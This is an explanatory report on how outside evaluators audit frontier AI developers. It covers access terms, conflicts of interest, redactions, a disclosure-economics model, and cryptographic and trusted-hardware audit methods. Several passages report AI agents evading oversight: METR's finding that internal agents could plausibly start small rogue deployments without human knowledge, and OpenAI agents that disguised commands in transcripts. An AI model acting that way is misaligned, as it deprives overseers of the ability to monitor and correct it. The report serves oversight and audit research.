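| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four agreed areas | – | OpenAI's offices and devices; pre-approved staff contacts |
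| METR at OpenAI | – | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, within the agreed run and resources | No fee, under METR's policy | OpenAI's offices and devices |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Agreed topic; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI's offices and devices; OpenAI approves each evaluator |
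| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals during training | Agreed topic, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | OpenAI's offices and devices |

The rule about offices and devices applies to sensitive material at all four organisations, according to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before they move between an evaluating organisation and the company it evaluates, because an evaluator might otherwise go easy on a company that could soon offer them a job.

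Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can run some of their own tests. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee could help with an obstructive manager, but it is part of the organisation under assessment.

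### Scoped access and the promise of employee-level access

OpenAI's agreements give less than Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. If someone outside Apollo's list of approved contacts approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also pointed out that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

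OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about something they learned informally.

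The narrow scope lets METR concentrate on one very large training run, where it can choose its own priorities and repeat its searches as it learns more. OpenAI also has reasons to be careful with its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Making evaluators use company devices in company offices reduces the risk that attackers will get a company's secrets through an evaluator.

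But security doesn't explain why evaluators on those devices can't talk freely to staff. Neither does the lack of standards for evaluators' access, since Anthropic said in September that there were none and still gave METR nearly the same access as an employee. The critics' strongest evidence comes from OpenAI itself. An employee who had heard about the message board in May might have told an evaluator about it or mentioned it on Slack, but an evaluator working from a list of files and approved contacts would have had to know what to ask for.

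Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the four groups as credible choices and says they are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. But he also thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge, because its announcement cited the Accord but not the pledge.

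### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

In all of these arrangements, the developer decided who got access. OpenAI can also screen individual Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could use the same veto to keep out a persistent critic. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference unless the evaluator reported whom the company had rejected and why.

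Payment is the most familiar problem. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It depends on donors, including foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, such as about $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Credits are much less worrying than a fee because nobody at METR can take them as pay, but METR would have to find the money elsewhere if a company withdrew them.

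Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. One client's fees may matter little to a firm of its size, and it has a reputation to protect. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $200 million a year on average, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. If other developers also fund their own evaluators, most of the people who know how to evaluate AI systems could end up paid by the companies they evaluate.

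Goodfire is harder to call an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and helping to debug a training run is a different service from checking a claim about it. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is still awkward to make an independent assessment of a company that might buy you.

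An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need to be invited back, and that can affect what it writes. To its credit, METR disclosed this in its Hugging Face report. Its work relies on good relations with companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

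Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

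Social ties between evaluators and AI companies are a fair concern, but a hard one to act on, because few people understand the most advanced models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Accenture may have fewer social ties to Anthropic, but Anthropic is a paying client. Using several evaluators with different weaknesses would help if they examined some of the same questions, but OpenAI has mostly given its four groups different questions.

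Gyges's objection about revocable access is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a supervisor has the state's authority, and a bank can't remove one for writing an unwelcome report. METR remains at Anthropic by agreement. A contract could make access harder to revoke by fixing its length in advance and letting the company end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. Funding from a shared pool would remove the financial pressure, but it wouldn't give the evaluator a right to stay.

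### Staff who talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

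The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's evidence. The two accounts may also overlap more than they seem to, since an employee could share information with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a company rule about how to do so. Either way, an OpenAI employee who read about the case might well hesitate before talking to METR. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect employees and the company's secrets.

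Under the November terms, Apollo's duty to involve OpenAI makes it hard for employees who aren't on the approved list to raise a concern in private. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 doesn't cover warnings given to an evaluator. OpenAI could let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence and protect its secrets by using its right to review their reports before publication.

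## What auditors may publish, and how to read redactions

A company's right to review an auditor's report can cover a few trade secrets or the whole text. METR first worked on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, under a confidentiality agreement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings with anyone outside the companies. By 2025 METR was publishing reports with some passages removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: further details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of the missing material had affected METR's conclusions.

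METR can avoid the problem by working without the company's involvement, as it says it did when evaluating several DeepSeek models. But an evaluator who works this way sees no internal records, the material a company most wants to control.

### From private report to public text

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

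If METR learned that one company's monitoring system had a gap, it would first describe the gap in a private report to that company. The company would then decide which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have METR leave out a detail or hide which company it came from. METR would write the public report using what the company had approved. A week before publication, METR sent all the companies a draft for information and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

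The companies therefore controlled the release of their own information but had no right to approve the report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit whole reports for approval. Under the new terms, no company could block METR's overall conclusion that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

METR described the weaknesses of this procedure. A company could leave without any announcement if it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished had started. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report offers little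 help in judging which of the four is safest.

METR contested relatively few redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. Most careful authors would cut such claims. The decision not to contest a redaction is more worrying, because readers have no way to judge it.

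### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The redactions were much heavier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs on the work between August 12 and October 29 and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts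 for a future model.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not use them, so its assessment rests on records and interviews.

Most of METR's team concluded that, on tasks where success can be clearly defined, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wrote that a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

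The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

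METR also estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may wait weeks for a training run to finish.

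### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (model improvements that come from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

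The redactions affected METR's main questions to different degrees:

| Question | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic improving its models faster? | The AECI trend, including unreleased models, and the results of other ways to analyse it | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of this is due to AI? | METR's estimate, the staff polls and some remarks from interviews | METR's main reasons for the estimate |
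| Will the acceleration continue? | METR's general conclusions | The analysis of bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts |

On the first question, the published evidence points in the same direction as METR's conclusion, but some estimates are as low as 1.1, so it can't rule out a very small acceleration. The second question is harder for an outsider to judge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are among the redactions. She works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report. The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for rapid progress that AI plausibly caused.

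Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended them on X in similar terms. According to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

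This reason is plausible. A rival that learned which methods had worked best at Anthropic, or what was holding its researchers back, would know where to direct its own effort. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive argues, helping rivals speed up would also harm people outside Anthropic. But the same reason could justify redacting nearly any detail about a company's research progress. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

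Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full version. A subpoena is more promising than a demand to publish everything, because it would give the evidence to people who could act on it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

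### The negotiations over publication

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that an evaluator's staff would take them to a rival.

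One of these people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure is fairly mild if it applies to individuals, since METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Having an observer from the company would also protect secrets, but it would make employees less likely to speak openly.

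Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. METR's assessment, published three weeks later, was a clear example, because an estimate of algorithmic progress is both a trade secret and some of the best evidence of whether AI development is speeding up.

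Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic wrote that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but that dangerous or commercially sensitive details had to stay private. 春夏冬 reported in its headline that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, while EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings. These reports can both be true, because Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a conclusion but can remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

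OpenAI has the right to review assessors' reports. It also bars assessors from relying on something an employee mentioned in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it as an official statement or the assessor finds independent proof.

There are good reasons for this rule. An employee may be mistaken or may know only one team's practice, and an attestation gives outsiders a specific claim that they can hold the company to if it later turns out false. But an assessor who asks for one has to reveal what they are looking into, and perhaps who told them. If the company declines, the assessor needs documents or logs that may lie outside the agreed access. The rule would do less damage if assessors could at least publish that they had asked for an attestation and not received one.

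The table compares the terms of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the evaluator can disclose about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | All findings, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing, without permission |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Its own non-public facts; it could also leave silently | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
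| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depend on it |
| OpenAI's assessors, from November 2026 | Review before publication; staff statements need attestation or proof | Transluce will report refused requests for access and their effect on its conclusions |

Evaluators have clearly gained freedom since 2023, mainly in what they can conclude and what they can reveal about the gaps. Companies still decide how much of their own evidence the public sees.

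The terms also cover when an evaluator may publish. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its staff finished work there, whereas the Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered agents that the companies were using in February and March. Companies keep replacing their models, so two months is a long delay. If the review period had a fixed end, after which the evaluator could publish with the disputed passages blacked out, a company could not delay a report by arguing about it.

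### Reading a redaction summary

METR now begins its reports with a redaction summary, which states whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader can take this to mean that the published argument is roughly the one that persuaded METR.

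On the same day as the acceleration assessment, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states in its summary that it describes all redactions that were important to its conclusions. This means that METR has told readers where the important gaps are, not that Anthropic removed nothing important. The summary of the acceleration assessment is the least reassuring of the three, but also the most useful, because readers learn from it that the published evidence is not the main basis for the conclusions.

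An evaluator needs the unredacted report to summarize the redactions and judge whether they matter, because the redacted version shows only where text was removed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and summarized what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

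A report with no redactions can still give outsiders little to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February 2026 report by Anthropic that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of their results. METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

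A company can also remove a question from an audit before the auditor has answered it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion that could be redacted. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed the change. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

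### The economics of withheld evidence

Missing evidence can be a reason for suspicion. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that buyers can infer that a product is bad when its seller stays silent about quality. This inference requires that disclosure cost nothing, that buyers can check what is disclosed, and that they know the seller has the information.

Suppose each developer has one piece of evidence about its model's safety, with a quality between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), and every value is equally likely. If all developers kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5. Any developer with evidence better than 0.5 would gain by publishing it. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible evidence has nothing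 to gain from publishing.

AI companies don't behave like this, and most of those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index reported no risk evaluations at release. This may be partly because they hadn't done the tests, or because few customers took silence as a sign of bad results. A developer may also have a good reason to keep evidence secret.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed how such an excuse stops the process. In his model, investors don't know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. The mathematics is the same if readers know that a developer has evidence but don't know whether the developer is free to publish it.

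Let *q* be the share of evidence that must stay secret for a legitimate reason, such as the risk of misuse, and suppose that this has nothing to do with its quality. A developer that is free to publish will do so if its evidence is better than readers would otherwise assume. Call that cut-off *t*. The withheld evidence then consists of two groups:

- legitimate secrets, which make up a share *q* of all evidence and have an average quality of 1/2;
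- evidence that developers could have published but chose to hide, which makes up a share (1 − *q*)*t* and has an average quality of *t*/2.

Readers can't tell the groups apart, so they judge all withheld evidence by its overall average. At the cut-off, a developer does equally well by publishing or hiding, so this average must equal *t*:

*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

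If a quarter of the evidence must stay secret, √*q* is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Developers hide everything below 1/3 that they could have published. That is a third of the remaining three quarters, or another 25 percent of all evidence, so readers never see half of it. The total share of withheld evidence is always √*q*, which has a surprising consequence when legitimate secrets are rare:

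| Evidence that must stay secret | Cut-off | All evidence withheld | Share of withheld evidence that developers chose to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

A few legitimate secrets let developers hide much more evidence that is merely unflattering. If 1 percent of the evidence is truly too sensitive to publish, developers withhold 10 percent, nine tenths of it only because it is unflattering. This also hurts honest developers. In the case where a quarter of the evidence is legitimately secret, a developer with excellent evidence that it can't publish gets the same rating, 1/3, as one that is hiding something terrible.

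The model simplifies a great deal. In AI, the evidence that is most dangerous to publish may also be the most alarming, such as proof that an AI system can help design a pathogen. If legitimate secrets had an average quality of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cut-off would fall from 0.33 to about 0.22, and developers would publish more because readers would judge silence more harshly. The model also assumes that readers notice the silence, which they can't do if a company may leave an assessment without an announcement, as the companies in METR's pilot could.

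The model also can't be used directly to judge Anthropic. In the model, everyone agrees on what counts as good evidence, but proof that AI is rapidly speeding up research might alarm a regulator and please an investor. METR also saw the withheld evidence and published a conclusion that took it into account, so readers of its assessment can learn more than they could from the redactions alone. The model applies better to the redacted details, where readers know that Anthropic removed something important and have only the company's explanation of why.

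### Certifying the redactions

An auditor could solve much of this problem without publishing the secrets by examining each redaction and certifying those that have a legitimate reason. Readers would judge certified redactions by the average quality of legitimate secrets, 1/2. They would know that the developer could have published anything uncertified, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument would apply again and developers would gain nothing by hiding that material. If a quarter of cases involve legitimate secrets, the withheld share would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent. Developers with legitimate secrets would see their rating rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so they should want their redactions certified.

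The auditor doesn't have to be perfect. If it certifies one in ten unjustified redactions, and developers must decide what to hide before they know its verdict, the cut-off is about 0.09. Developers then withhold about 32 percent of all evidence, which is much closer to the ideal 25 percent than to 50 percent.

METR can use its redaction summaries to state whether redacted evidence mattered to its conclusions, but in the acceleration assessment it did not certify that the redactions were necessary. To do that, an auditor would have to check whether redacting less would still have protected each secret. For example, Anthropic might have been able to publish an estimate of algorithmic progress as a broad range, without the methods behind it.

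METR would also find it hard to refuse a certificate, because it depends on the companies for access. A better certifier would be a body whose future access the company doesn't control. In formal proceedings, the European Commission can already make a developer justify each deletion. In the United States, a congressional committee could subpoena the unredacted report and have cleared experts review the redactions.

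Companies could also put an end date on redactions that protect a commercial lead. Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to a rival two years later, when the methods are old. If Anthropic published them then, outsiders could check both METR's conclusions and the company's reasons for the redactions. Evidence that would help someone build a weapon would need to stay secret longer, and a certifier could make that distinction when it approved the redaction.

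## Proving facts about a system without handing it over

Even a certifier who publishes nothing has to read a company's secrets before vouching for the company. A developer can limit what information outsiders take away by controlling how they get access, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do by using company offices and devices. For some claims, the developer can instead prove a single fact while keeping the underlying information private. These proofs use decades-old cryptography, but for models of commercial size they are still prototypes.

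### Controlled access

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a guide to the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to AI systems. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project.

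Their "Access–Risk Matrix" lists kinds of access down the side and things that could go wrong along the top. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low one that it contributes only indirectly. This is part of the matrix, with a dash where the full version has no rating:

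| Access | Copying the model | Learning to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

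The full matrix also covers stolen logins, access that continues after the job ends, and the use of a model to cause real harm. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while queries and test results carry the least.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of their real-world examples don't involve auditors. In one that comes close, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Queries also have a high rating for "bypassing safeguards", but getting past the safeguards is often the purpose of the audit, so a developer can't remove that risk without cancelling the test. It can only limit how long the test lasts and agree in advance who will hear about the results.

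Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. They don't work out what each control costs the audit, which the last column of this table adds:

| Measure | Risk it mainly reduces | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company devices in a secure room, with no export of files | Copying the model; accidental exposure | The auditor can't reanalyse the material later, and other researchers can't repeat the work |
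| Rate limits | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Fewer tests, so rare failures are harder to find |
| Time limits and logins that expire | Access that outlasts the job | Less time to follow up a surprise |
| Session logs | Theft or misuse by an evaluator's staff | The developer can see what the auditor looked for and may learn the test questions |
| Access only to named files | Learning how to rebuild the model | The auditor has to know in advance what to ask for |

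A rate limit that seems generous can keep an auditor from showing that failures are rare. If a developer allows 500 queries a day, an auditor who sees no failures needs six days to show with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 queries. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 would take about 300,000 queries, or 600 days. A developer worried that the answers could be used to imitate the model could set a much higher limit for auditors who work on the developer's premises and can't take the answers with them.

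Session logs also don't have to give the developer a daily record of the auditor's suspicions. The developer could encrypt the logs and leave the key with a third party, who would release it only if there were signs of a leak, so the logs would still deter theft.

Some companies may prefer to give the deepest access to their internal auditors, who report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this exposes fewer secrets but raises more doubts about independence. Their options for protecting sensitive material include clean rooms and limits on time and query rates, so even employees may work under some of the same restrictions as external auditors.

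### Committing to records in advance

Secure rooms protect the developer from the auditor, but the auditor also needs protection from a developer that might edit its records before handing them over. A hash function can provide this by turning a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash now, which cryptographers call a commitment, and reveal the file next year so that anyone can check that it hasn't changed.

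A developer with many files can commit to all of them by publishing one hash. Suppose it has eight log files:

1. It hashes each file, which gives eight hashes, *h*1 to *h*8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives *h*12, *h*34, *h*56 and *h*78.
3. It does the same again, which gives *h*1234 and *h*5678.
4. It hashes those two together and publishes the result, called the root.

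Months later, an auditor asks for file 3. The developer hands over the file and three "sibling" hashes, *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The auditor hashes the file to get *h*3, combines it with *h*4 to get *h*34, combines that with *h*12 to get *h*1234, and combines that with *h*5678. If the result matches the published root, this is the file the developer committed to. The auditor learns nothing useful about the other seven files.

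Each doubling of the number of records adds one sibling hash to the proof. A million records need 20, because 2 to the power 20 is just over a million, and 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The developer should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, if a record could only contain "approved" or "rejected", an outsider who had its hash could hash both words and see which matched.

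Commitments make spot checks much stronger because the developer can't swap in a clean record after hearing which ones the auditor wants. If 1 percent of a million committed records reveal a problem, an auditor who picks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one of them. A company could also publish the hash of an unredacted report beside the redacted version, so that if the full report is released later, readers can check that nobody has rewritten it.

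A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer published the root, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Some of the Hugging Face transcripts, for example, contained commands that OpenAI's agents had disguised, and a matching hash would not have revealed the disguise.

A commitment also can't show that the set is complete, because the developer may have left a log file out of the tree. Numbering the records makes gaps easier to see. Publishing a new root every hour also helps, since the developer must decide what to omit before it knows what an investigator will ask about. The best check is a second set of records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's account of how much computing it supplied.

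### A sealed test on trusted hardware

An auditor may want to keep the test questions from the developer, while the developer wants to keep the weights from the auditor. A trusted execution environment can satisfy both. This is a sealed section of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The computer's chip can also sign a statement about which software it is running, using a key that nobody can extract.

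Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such hardware. It works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing this key and a hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model with the key and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the test.
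4. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

The developer can later serve the model from similar hardware, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each user then gets a signed statement linking the answer they received to the tested model.

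Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. An audit with 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly four days instead of 50 minutes. The sealed environment couldn't use a GPU, and running the model on general-purpose processors caused most of the slowdown. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal amount.

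The sealed environment also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model on a GPU. Their system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike, which could matter a great deal in a safety audit.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype this was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so an auditor of Anthropic might want a different supplier. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into sealed environments. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but it would also give thieves more systems to attack, and breaking into any one of them would be enough to steal the weights.

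Companies have their own reasons to improve this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes work with the security company Pattern Labs on servers that can read encrypted data only after proving that they are trustworthy. Anthropic wants these servers partly to protect its own model weights. If it ran its models this way for customers, adding a sealed audit would be much cheaper than building a system for it from scratch.

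### Zero-knowledge proofs and published code

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be "the model with this published commitment produced this answer to this prompt". Because the evidence is mathematical, there is no need to trust a chip maker.

The checker can verify the model's calculation without repeating it. The calculation consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³ steps. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² steps. For *n* = 10,000, the test takes less than 1/3,000 as many steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, a false *C* has at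 most a 1/*p* chance of passing.

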